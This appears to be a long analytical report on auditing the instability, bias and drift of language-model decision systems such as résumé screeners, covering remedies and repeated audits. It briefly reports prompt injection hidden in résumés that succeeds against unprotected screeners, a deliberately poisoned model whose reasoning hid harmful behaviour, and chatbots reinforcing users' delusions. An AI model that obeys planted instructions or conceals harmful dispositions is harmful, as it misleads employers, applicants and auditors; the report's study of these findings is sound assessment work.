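Bias risk exceeded volatility risk in all 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested, which are now old. ALBERT had the highest volatility risk, 0.076 out of a total risk of 0.329. In a separate comparison, chat versions of Llama 2 had less bias risk but more volatility risk than the base versions. The volatility figures are low partly because the formula counts only changes of direction, so a model whose probability swings between 0.55 and 0.95 has a volatility risk of zero. The framework also covers only stereotypes, so it would not detect a screener that treats individuals erratically for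 reasons unrelated to any group.

### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

Measuring arbitrariness does not settle whether it is unfair. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision usually isn't unfair. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they use the word for decisions made by a method that serves the decision-maker's own goals poorly. A lender that turns away good borrowers loses money, but borrowers have no general right to have the lender pursue profit efficiently, so the lender's incompetence alone does not wrong them.

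Creel and Hellman answer the objection that like cases should be treated alike. They argue that two people are alike only in relation to some purpose, such as finding good employees. Treating them differently then means that the method serves its purpose badly, which is a complaint Creel and Hellman have already rejected.

They allow exceptions. An employer that announces its criteria may owe applicants a decision based on them, since people spend time applying in reliance on the announcement, though the authors are unsure how far this goes. Criminal justice carries its own duty of accuracy. A customer's claim to a refund from a bank and a patient's claim to competent triage also seem to be exceptions, since the customer is owed the money regardless of the bank's interests. The argument is therefore most persuasive for hiring and ordinary lending, and much less so for complaints and medicine.

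Scale changes Creel and Hellman's conclusion, even for hiring. According to a 2021 report they cite, over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening supplier. If many employers rely on one system, or on systems trained on similar data, the same person may be rejected everywhere. Exclusion from most of a job market is a serious harm that an arbitrary criterion cannot justify. Because the wrong is the repeated exclusion of the same people, they recommend adding randomness, for instance by choosing at random among equally accurate models for each decision.

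A flip rate combines randomness between runs with sensitivity to irrelevant details such as wording or layout, and Creel and Hellman's argument gives a reason to separate the two. Suppose ten employers use the same language model, and an applicant has an even chance with each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of ten rejections is about one in 1,000. Randomness between runs therefore spreads rejections across applicants, much as Creel and Hellman recommend. But if the model reliably marks the applicant down because of a résumé's layout, all ten employers may reject that person for the same irrelevant reason. Sensitivity to such details can be worse than chance in this respect, even when it produces fewer contradictions.

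Priest cites Creel and Hellman for the view that arbitrariness at scale matters morally in its own right. To show the harm they describe, an assessor would have to test whether the same people receive unfavourable decisions across the prompts and models that different firms use. A disagreement rate of 3.8 per cent at one firm does not by itself show that harm.

### People are inconsistent too

Defenders of automated decisions can fairly point out that human judgement is erratic. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. In an interview for Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman recalled asking insurance executives how much two of their underwriters would differ when pricing the same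 case. They expected about 10 per cent. The measured difference was 55 per cent, according to getAbstract's *You've Got a "Noise" Problem and You Don't Even Know It*.

These figures can't be compared directly with an instability floor, because they measure amounts and compare different people with each other. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, lists three components of human inconsistency: some people are harsher overall, people react differently to particular cases, and the same person decides differently on different days. Only the third resembles a model that gives different decisions on identical input.

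An applicant assigned to a recruiter by chance is exposed to all three, so the invented firm should measure them. It could give the same 200 résumés to two recruiters and ask each to reread some of them a few weeks later. Suppose the recruiters disagree with each other on 25 per cent of the résumés, while repeated runs of the screener disagree on 10 per cent and another acceptable prompt changes its decision on 15 per cent. The screener then exposes applicants to less chance than the recruiters did.

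That would be a good reason to prefer the screener to the old process, but not to ignore its instability. Rereading 200 résumés takes recruiters days, whereas running them through a model again costs very little. The comparison also leaves out scale. Ten recruiters at ten firms have different quirks, so an applicant one of them dislikes can try the others.

Human decision-makers can also keep a model's arbitrariness from affecting outcomes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run during a real admissions cycle at a selective US university. The researchers built two equally accurate models that predicted each applicant's chance of admission, and chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. The two models placed over 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Across 19,545 applications,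 showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

The officers could read the whole application, and the university never rejected or advanced anyone on the score alone. Recruiters who read only shortlisted résumés do not see those of the rejected applicants. Lee and colleagues tested only whether the score changed the officers' decisions, so their result does not show that two officers would have agreed about the same applicant.

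### A lottery among near-equal candidates

If 40 applicants are about equally good and the firm can interview 20, drawing lots is arguably fairer than pretending to rank them. Creel and Hellman note that people often see lotteries as a model of fair procedure. On this view, a screener that is unstable only on borderline applicants does no harm, and using one may be more honest than having a recruiter invent reasons.

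The argument depends on who is in the lottery and what their odds are. The firm found earlier that 20 of 100 applicants had even odds. It can mix those 20 résumés with others and ask recruiters to rate them all without seeing the screener's decisions. If the recruiters also find the 20 borderline, the screener is behaving roughly like a fair lottery. If ten clearly meet the requirements and ten clearly do not, the screener is making errors at random.

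Equal candidates should also have equal chances. A model may give one borderline applicant a 70 per cent chance and another 30 per cent because only one of their résumés uses bullet points. An open draw among applicants whom the firm has judged equal would give each the same chance, and the firm could explain it to the people who lost.

It also matters whether the favourable outcome is scarce. A firm with 20 interview slots has to turn someone away, but a bank can refund every customer it owes, so it has no reason to draw lots among them. Where the outcome is not scarce, Marx and colleagues suggest considering the favourable decision for people on whom competing models disagree. Singh and Castillo found that a similar policy, giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models, was effective in their setting. This protects the individual, but the organisation has to accept being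 lenient too often.

### When one group receives the less stable decisions

Instability may affect one group more than another without changing the adverse-impact ratio. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants in each group meet the firm's requirements, and the screener shortlists 300 people from each group. It shortlists qualified applicants from group A 95 per cent of the time, so that group's shortlist has 285 qualified applicants and 15 unqualified ones. It shortlists qualified applicants from group B 75 per cent of the time, so that group's shortlist has 225 qualified applicants and 75 unqualified ones. The ratio is 1, but a qualified applicant from group B is five times as likely to be rejected as one from group A.

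If everyone with the same qualification status has the same odds, the instability floor is about 6 per cent in group A and 25 per cent in group B. The screener works much worse for group B, which is a disparity in the ordinary sense, and an assessment should report it even though the selection rates are equal. It would be harder to call this disparate impact in the legal sense, because a disparate impact claim usually starts from a difference in outcomes.

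The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In predictions of violent reoffending from the COMPAS records, Marx and colleagues found that competing models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of African Americans and 37.2 per cent of White people. Cooper and colleagues found almost identical self-consistency across racial groups in COMPAS data, and rarely found a group difference in other data. The studies used different kinds of models and different measures. Marx and colleagues counted everyone whom at least one competing model could reclassify, while Cooper and colleagues measured how often two typical models disagree. A group with many people near the decision threshold can score high on the first measure even if two typical models rarely disagree about its members.

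To test whether the floor differs between two groups, the firm can run 200 applicants from each group five times and compare the results. It then shuffles the group labels among the applicants several thousand times, keeping each person's runs together, and recalculates the difference each time. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. With floors near 10 per cent, this design reliably detects only differences of about 6 percentage points or more.

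Equal floors can still hide the two patterns described earlier. A fifth of group A might have even odds of either answer while the rest always get the same one, and everyone in group B might have a 5 per cent chance of an unusual answer. Cooper and colleagues compare the whole distributions with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the area between the two groups' cumulative curves of self-consistency. It is 0.16 in this example. In their data it was 0.007 for COMPAS and 0.127 for an older income dataset, where predictions for men were less consistent. The distance is never negative and chance alone makes it positive, so the firm should also compare it with the distances it gets from shuffled labels.

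A higher floor in group B may arise because the screener responds to group membership, or because group B includes more borderline applicants or has a selection rate closer to 50 per cent, where repeated decisions can disagree more often. Comparing applicants with similar qualifications helps to distinguish these explanations. The firm can also run the same résumés several times under names typical of each group. If the decisions vary more between runs under group B names, the names are making them less stable. If they don't, the extra instability comes from something else in the applications, though it still affects members of group B.

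## Making decisions more stable before assessing them

An organisation can reduce the instability it finds by changing how its system makes decisions. The extra effort ranges from none to having a person read every doubtful case. Each change removes only some sources of instability, so the right one depends on why the system's decisions are unstable.

### Setting the temperature to zero

Setting the temperature to zero, where the provider allows it, can make a model's decisions more stable at no extra cost. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried this on the four models they ran on their own machine, repeating every patient vignette five times. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B then gave the same decision on every repeat of a vignette. Phi-3 Mini's rate of disagreement between repeats fell from 23.8 to 2.7 per cent, and the researchers could not explain the remaining disagreement.

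They also tested GPT-OSS 20B through the hosting company Groq. Its floor fell from 10.0 per cent at a temperature of 1 to 2.4 per cent at zero. All the remaining disagreement was in decisions about referral and admission. Over 400 requests, the service returned 48 different system fingerprints, which are codes for the server set-up behind a reply. An assessor should therefore still repeat cases at a temperature of zero, preferably when the service is busy.

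Many current models no longer let programmers set the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, programmers must remove the temperature from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons. Some software drops the setting silently. OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it will ignore a temperature sent to that model. A firm's log could then show a temperature of zero that never took effect.

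When setting the temperature to zero works and the answer is a single word, every applicant gets the more likely answer. Someone with a 0.51 chance of being shortlisted always passes, and someone with a 0.49 chance always fails. This is a different decision rule from sampling, so Bellibatlu and colleagues warn against auditing at zero if the deployed system samples its answers. Suppose a name raises an applicant's chance from 0.49 to 0.51. At a temperature of 1 that is a difference of 2 percentage points, but at zero it changes the result from fail to pass. A name that raises the chance from 0.60 to 0.90 makes a difference of 30 percentage points at 1 but none at zero, because the applicant passes either way.

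When a model reasons before answering, temperature zero selects the most likely word at each step, but the resulting answer may not be the one the model would give most often over many sampled runs.

### Removing the effect of other people's requests

Repeated runs at temperature zero can still disagree, largely because of how servers group requests. Software can remove this disagreement by adding numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models. In 50 trials with changing groups of requests, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while the new mode produced only one in every test.

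The method makes models run more slowly. Thinking Machines needed 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34 per cent. Results were worse for larger models, where *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the method cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a group of 11 on a shared server needed repeatable output, the whole group slowed down and throughput fell by 56 per cent.

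Newer designs lose much less speed. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every group to one fixed size, which raised throughput by 15 to 324 per cent over the earlier approach. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast calculations and holds constant only the choices that normally depend on the group. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also describes repeatable calculations with minimal overhead.

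Speed would hardly matter to the invented firm, which makes 2,000 short decisions, but the firm cannot change the software on its provider's servers. It could run an open model itself, but replacing the model would probably change far more decisions than rounding does. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a server, the answer changed for 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent. Random word choice at the default temperature usually causes much more disagreement than that.

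Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only while the hardware, software version, number format and division of work among processors stay the same. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for another widely used program, describes the feature as still in beta and lists the models it works on. Failures are most likely after an upgrade. An assessor can check for them by keeping a set of nearly tied cases and comparing the full replies from before and after the upgrade, since the text often changes even when the decision does not.

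### Taking a majority vote

Voting works with any hosted model. The firm runs each résumé an odd number of times and takes the more common answer.

Suppose an applicant has a 0.7 chance of being shortlisted on each run. A vote over five runs shortlists them if at least three runs do, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

Two separate votes then disagree with probability 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.27, compared with 0.42 for two single runs. Voting doesn't make the decision more stable for an applicant with even odds, because the vote is equally likely to go either way however many runs it includes.

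| Chance of being shortlisted on one run | Single run | Vote over 3 | Vote over 5 | Vote over 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The table gives the probability that two separate decisions disagree. For the applicant with a 0.55 chance, the firm would need a vote over about 375 runs to reduce the probability of disagreement to 0.05.

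Bellibatlu and colleagues found the same pattern in real decisions. Voting over three runs lowered their main model's floor from 8.7 to 6.3 per cent, and voting over five lowered it to 5.3 per cent, a reduction of 39 per cent (interval 18 to 64). On the four local models, the five-run reduction ranged from 8 to 47 per cent. Of the 21 combinations of patient and decision that ever changed, 11 had observed rates between 0.3 and 0.7, where voting helps least.

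The effect of voting on the firm's floor of 0.10 therefore depends on how the instability is spread across applicants. If it comes from 20 applicants in 100 with even odds of either decision, voting leaves the floor at 0.10. If all 100 applicants each have a 5 per cent chance of an unusual answer, a vote over five runs reduces it to about 0.002. The firm can tell which pattern it has by logging how each vote split.

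The firm doesn't always need all five runs. It can stop once three answers agree, because any remaining runs cannot change the majority. If 80 of 100 applicants get the same answer every time and the other 20 have even odds of either answer, the firm needs about 3.2 runs per applicant on average.

### Balancing the order

Voting over identical requests preserves any position effect, because every run uses the same order. If the firm compares candidates side by side, it can spread the same number of runs over different orders. With four candidates, four orders are enough to put each person in every position once: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC.

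This gives every candidate the same positions, but it may not produce a winner. In the earlier example of 200 pairs, reversing the order changed the winner in 70, and averaging over both orders turns those 70 into ties. The firm then needs a rule for ties, and choosing the first-listed candidate would bring the position effect back. Balancing positions also doesn't remove any effect of which candidates share a list. The firm can check for that effect by regrouping the candidates at random and repeating the comparison.

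The gain from averaging over option orders depends on how much order affected the decisions. Priest averaged Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the three possible remedies. For the complaints that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten, the share of paired versions with different decisions about money went from 3.3 to 3.2 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Option order had caused little of the variation between versions, so averaging could not remove much of it. A firm whose model strongly favours the last résumé could gain much more.

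### Rewriting every case in one style

If a system's decisions depend on how people write, the organisation can have a model rewrite every case in the same style before the system decides it. Priest tested this on 500 complaints in 36 styles each. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 18,000 texts in plain, neutral, polite and chronological prose, with instructions to preserve every fact and claim. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then each decided the standardised complaints.

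The scale scores no action as 0, a non-monetary remedy as 1 and money as 2. GPT-4o-mini's gap between college and high-school styles fell by 94 per cent, from 0.031 to 0.002. Its gap between high and low socioeconomic status fell by 87 per cent, from 0.024 to 0.003. The reduction in the status gap looks smaller for monetary awards alone, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points. Priest also repeated the decisions for 100 complaints on a single day, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm either reduction.

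The same rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps, from slightly favouring older and college-educated styles to favouring younger and less educated ones by nearly as much. This reversal did recur in the same-day check, and an assessor who checked only GPT-4o-mini would have missed it. The rewriting had removed most differences in grammar and formality but not in vocabulary, where the original style still explained 32 per cent of the variation, down from 72.

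Individual decisions did not become detectably more stable. The average difference between two versions of a complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138 on GPT-4o-mini's scale, which could be due to chance, and rose from 0.084 to 0.085 on Jev's. Priest suggests that a standardising rewrite is itself a new paraphrase, so it can remove a consistent advantage for one group while leaving the decision sensitive to wording.

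Rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and averaging the results reduced the differences by 18 and 19 per cent. Averaging any three decisions would have produced some of this reduction. Taking a majority vote across the three styles reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement about money only from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent, a change that is again within the range expected by chance.

Rewriting a text can also change the facts in it. Two independent models checked the standardised texts for material changes of fact. At least one model flagged 6.5 per cent of the texts, though both flagged the same text in only 0.2 per cent of cases. A firm that rewrites résumés should compare a sample with the originals. The rewriting model also reads whatever the applicant typed, including hidden instructions. Roy and colleagues found that such instructions succeeded about 96 per cent of the time against an unprotected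 screener, but less than 6 per cent when the prompt clearly separated résumé text from instructions.

### Sending unstable cases to a person

The most expensive remedy is to have the system decide only the cases on which it gives consistent answers. Some systems output a measure of their uncertainty, but OpenAI's guide also instructs programmers to remove the settings that return word probabilities when they use a reasoning model. A firm using such a model has to find unstable cases by running each case more than once.

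Suppose the firm runs all 2,000 résumés five times and refers every split result to a recruiter. If a fifth of applicants have even odds of either answer, recruiters receive about 375 of those 400 people, and the other 25 get five matching answers by chance. If everyone has a 5 per cent chance of an unusual answer, recruiters receive about 450 people, most of them needlessly. Referring only the 3–2 splits would reduce the 450 to about 45, but in the first case it would leave the decisions for 150 of the 400 even-odds applicants to chance.

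*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that systems that withhold uncertain predictions can widen the difference between groups, and referral can do the same. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls referral "far from a neutral fix" because predictions tend to be more uncertain for under-represented groups. It also notes that accuracy can fall for the group where it was already lowest.

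Suppose a screener makes 10 errors on 100 applicants from group A and 20 on 100 from group B, and the firm refers the 20 least certain cases from each group to recruiters. The cases referred from group A include 8 of the 10 errors, which leaves 2 in 80, or 2.5 per cent. In group B the screener is often confident when it is wrong, so the referred cases include only 2 of the 20 errors, which leaves 18 in 80, or 22.5 per cent. The gap in error rates among the cases the screener still decides has doubled from 10 percentage points to 20. Even if recruiters decided every referred case correctly, there would still be 18 errors in group B and 2 in group A.

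Other evidence is more encouraging. Cooper and colleagues found that most group differences in error rates disappeared when they combined models and set aside the cases on which the models disagreed. Priest referred the 20 per cent of complaints on which Jev was least certain and detected no difference between writing styles, but did not treat this as evidence that there was none. Neither result covers what happened to people after a human took over their cases. The firm should therefore compare final decisions across groups, including those made by recruiters, as well as how often each group is referred and how long it waits.

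Recruiters should not see the model's votes. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, people likewise decide the uncertain cases they receive without seeing the model's prediction. The firm should also have two recruiters judge some referred cases independently, since people may often disagree about these applicants.

### Repeatable decisions can still be arbitrary

A firm can get a floor of zero without improving any decision. An example request in vLLM sets a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42, and produces the same text each time. If an applicant has a 70 per cent chance of being shortlisted, about 70 per cent of possible seeds would lead to shortlisting and the rest to rejection. Fixing one seed decides the applicant's outcome by chance once and then repeats it. Fixing the order of a list has a similar effect, because the same candidate benefits from the order every time.

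Using the same seed for every applicant can make the problem worse. In some software, it gives every applicant the same random number between 0 and 1, which acts as a hidden pass mark when the answer is one word. If the number is 0.9, only applicants whose chance of passing is above 0.9 pass, while at 0.1 nearly everyone does. Random variation then no longer averages out over a large pool, so the choice of seed can change both the selection rates and their ratio between groups.

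An assessor can see the alternative decisions only by varying the seed, order or wording that the firm has fixed. If the decisions change, the firm needs a job-related reason for choosing its version. Repeatability is not such a reason, although it does let an investigator reproduce a disputed decision.

Removing randomness can concentrate the harm on the same applicants. When ten employers use the same model, random sampling spreads the rejections across applicants. At temperature zero with the same prompt, all ten always reject an applicant who would have a 0.49 chance of acceptance under sampling.

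### Checking that a stable system still responds to merit

A remedy can make a system more stable by making it less responsive to everything, so the assessor should measure the response to materially changed facts as well as the floor. Priest's comparison of ways to award money shows why both are needed. The last column gives the difference in award rates between complaints with strengthened facts and the same complaints with weakened facts.

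| Rule for awarding money | Versions awarded money (per cent) | Pairs of versions that disagree (per cent) | Response to changed facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's own answer | 8.6 | 3.8 | 91.5 |
| Jev, cutoff on probability | 8.6 | 3.3 | 77.0 |
| Jev, cutoff, averaged over six orders | 8.6 | 3.2 | 78.0 |
| Jev, majority vote over six orders | 7.0 | 2.5 | 73.0 |
| Jev, most likely remedy | 6.6 | 2.5 | 72.5 |

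The two most stable rules responded least to changes in the facts. They also awarded money less often, which by itself lowers disagreement, so ranking by stability alone would favour them for the wrong reason. Standardising the style preserved more of the response to changed facts, with both systems keeping at least 96 per cent of it.

The invented firm could take 100 résumés, remove one required qualification from each, and run both versions before and after a remedy. If removing the qualification lowered the shortlisting rate by 40 points before the remedy but only 15 points after it, the remedy made the screener worse at screening, even if it also lowered the floor.

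### Assessing the remedied system

Every remedy creates a new configuration, so the firm cannot reuse its earlier floor, adverse-impact ratio or counterfactual audit. The assessor has to test the decisions applicants will now receive. For a five-run vote, the assessor should compare one complete vote with another. Bellibatlu and colleagues used separate groups of runs for the two votes, because votes that share runs will agree too often. Ten runs per résumé can be split into two five-run votes in 126 ways. In a counterfactual audit, the firm should likewise compare votes under the two names. If the system refers applicants to recruiters, the firm should include the recruiters' decisions.

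If the firm tries several remedies and keeps the one with the best figures, some of the measured improvement will be due to luck. It should choose the remedy on one set of applicants and assess it on another. Priest fixed the code and hypotheses before standardising any of the 500 complaints, then ran the analysis once, and so reported the unwelcome reversal in Jev's gaps instead of trying another style.

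## How long an assessment stays true when the provider can change the model

The invented firm can retest its screener when it edits its prompt or adds a vote, but it may not know when its provider changes something. Facchini found recent examples of version drift and product drift in providers' own documents. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter but left the model unchanged, which is version drift. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is product drift.

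A snapshot is a dated model version under a fixed identifier, so the model behind it should stay the same until the provider retires it. Other identifiers are pointers, which the provider moves to newer models as it releases them. When decisions change under either kind of identifier, a customer usually can't tell from the outputs which kind of drift caused the change.

### One audit, repeated over 13 months

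Facchini tested whether an audit of a model still holds a year later. Each model played a venture capitalist who reads a short pitch for a language-learning tool, decides whether to invest and names an amount in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins. Three of the six universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests per model.

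The audit ran on 14 September 2025, on the same date in 2026, and again five weeks later, making 248,400 requests in total. Of the four models in the first run, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available a year later. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for one year, the same interval as between the first two runs.

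GPT-4.1 kept its dated identifier, and Facchini sent it identical prompts. The table shows effects on the amount invested as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The comparison groups are non-elite universities, male founders, White American names and US universities.

| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
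|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects found a significant change between the two Septembers (*p* = 0.005). The preference for elite universities shrank to about four fifths of its earlier size. In euros, the average advantage fell from 16,950 to 12,966. The preference for French names disappeared.

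The evidence for any single change is weaker. With the 36 names as the sample size, none of the nine changes is significant after correction for multiple tests. Four are significant, including the elite and French ones, if every request counts as an independent observation, but the number of names is a better measure because a model may react to a particular name. The study could easily have missed a real change, because with 36 names it could reliably detect a change of about 0.18 in the elite effect, and the observed change was 0.10.

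The five-week repeat gives a rough idea of ordinary variation. The elite effect changed by only 0.01 in that time, and none of the nine effects changed detectably. But for female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names, the change over the year was less than twice the change over five weeks, so these effects may not have drifted.

Nearly all the fall in the elite preference came from one pair of universities. Harvard's average advantage over Utah dropped from 29,269 to 17,629 euros, while Oxford's over Sussex and Tsinghua's over Harbin hardly changed. Facchini's comparison of the pairs was exploratory. An auditor who had used only the British pair would have seen almost no drift. Comparing selection rates would have shown no drift, because GPT-4.1 invested in every founder in both years and varied only the amount.

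### What the repeated audit leaves open

In 2025 Facchini's software did not record which model version the provider reported using. Billing records support the identity of the other three models, but none survive for GPT-4.1, so the only evidence that the first wave used it is the code that sent the requests. If that code worked as written, something changed on OpenAI's side, but it is impossible to tell from the outputs whether the change was in the servers, a filter or the model itself.

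Facchini also developed the theory and main hypotheses after collecting the first two waves, and describes those results as a check for consistency with the theory, not a confirmatory test. The joint result would be stronger if the test had been fixed in advance.

Two measurements a year apart can't show when GPT-4.1 changed. It might have changed the day after the first audit or the day before the second. The study shows that the first audit stopped describing the model within a year, but not how long audits stay accurate in general.

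### When a successor takes over

Facchini compared each original model with the one its provider offered in September 2026. The table shows the preference for elite universities in two ways. OpenAI's two models ran on the same day, while the models in each of the other pairs ran a year apart.

| Original and successor | Effect size (*d*) | Average advantage in euros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37, then 0.34 | 12,966, then 24,987 |
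| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42, then 0.41 | 32,141, then 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24, then 0.77 | 31,421, then 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23, then 0.51 | 24,084, then 19,691 |

The nine effects, taken together, differed significantly in all four pairs. For the elite preference alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction across all the pairs.

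The standardised effect size and the advantage in euros often change differently when a provider changes the model. Mistral's effect size more than doubled while the advantage in euros shrank, because the new model's amounts varied much less, with a standard deviation of 39,000 euros instead of 106,000. At OpenAI, the advantage in euros nearly doubled while the effect size fell slightly. An auditor comparing an old result with a new one should therefore report the difference in its original units as well as the effect size.

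Both the old and new DeepSeek models favoured elite founders, but the new one did so less in the amounts it awarded and more in its choice of whom to fund. Among funded founders, the elite advantage fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros, so an audit of amounts alone would have shown an improvement. But the gap in the share of founders who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. The old model funded about 62 per cent of elite founders and 56 per cent of the others, and the new one about 91 and 57 per cent. If these were selection rates for protected groups, the adverse-impact ratio would have dropped from 0.89 to 0.63, falling below the traditional warning level.

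### Changes within weeks

Five of the models that Facchini tested in September 2026 were still available under the same identifiers five weeks later. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Mistral Large 2512 showed no change that remained significant after correction. Claude Fable 5.1's elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and its advantage in euros nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000. That change was significant even with names as the unit of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Facchini interprets this as instability in the model rather than drift.

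Claude's case is harder to settle. Facchini repeated each model only once, which is not enough to show how much Claude's results normally vary between runs. The October run was also odd, because the first fifth of the requests took 48 minutes and the remaining four fifths took 18.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that another Claude model had changed in some ways but not others. The study gave ten models moral dilemmas worded in logically equivalent ways, such as asking whether they approved of an action and then whether they opposed it. A side analysis compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 under an identifier that Anthropic describes as a fixed snapshot. With reasoning switched off, the effect of option order fell from 0.176 to 0.091, while the effect of swapping "approve" and "oppose" stayed at 0.273.

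The model had also begun to refuse two dilemmas about a vet. At a low reasoning setting, it produced 279 characters of reasoning in June and none in August. Huang could not identify the cause. The finding that the order effect halved rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, although two larger comparisons found similar falls. Someone who monitored only the "approve" and "oppose" measure would have concluded that nothing had changed.

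Other models in the study were steadier. When Huang sent identical prompts again, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 per cent of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8 per cent of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6 per cent of the time after 3 to 14 days, but its average position on the dilemmas barely moved, so its low agreement looks like ordinary randomness. An assessor who compares individual answers from two dates can easily mistake instability for drift.

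The drop in reasoning matters because reasoning can hide a model's other tendencies. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. Its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased when reasoning was off. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, in a model far smaller than most commercial ones, but a provider that cut the default amount of reasoning could still expose behaviour that an audit had missed, without retraining the model.

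### Identifiers that are meant to move

The largest reversal occurred under a model name that the provider can reassign to a different model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to users who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. In August 2025, the model behind the name gpt-5-chat-latest scored about ten times as high for harmful behaviour as for helpful behaviour. In October, the model behind the same name scored higher for helpful behaviour, by a similar factor.

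The August results came from an existing benchmark, so a difference in procedure could explain the reversal, though probably not all of it, because GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates. The size of the reversal is less certain, because the research assistants who also graded the October conversations scored helpful behaviour only about 2.6 times as high as harmful behaviour.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that a company can change a model's behaviour overnight while the version stays the same, but their example does not prove this. According to their appendix, OpenAI describes the identifier as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so customers should expect the model behind it to change. The finding is strong evidence against relying on an old audit of such an identifier, but it is not evidence that the behaviour of a fixed snapshot changes.

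Preview versions can disappear almost as quickly. During the research for *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, Google twice replaced the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two of the topics, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors, the newest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. An audit of a preview would have made the final model look much more dangerous than it was.

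### An early dispute about GPT-4

In the best-known early study of drift, from 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes in the models' mathematics, code and answers to sensitive questions. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured changed behaviour, not lost ability. In the study's first version, the test of recognising primes used only prime numbers, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would appear to have lost the ability to recognise primes even if it never had it. The coding test failed any program that would not run exactly as delivered, and the model's June version had started adding formatting marks around its programs.

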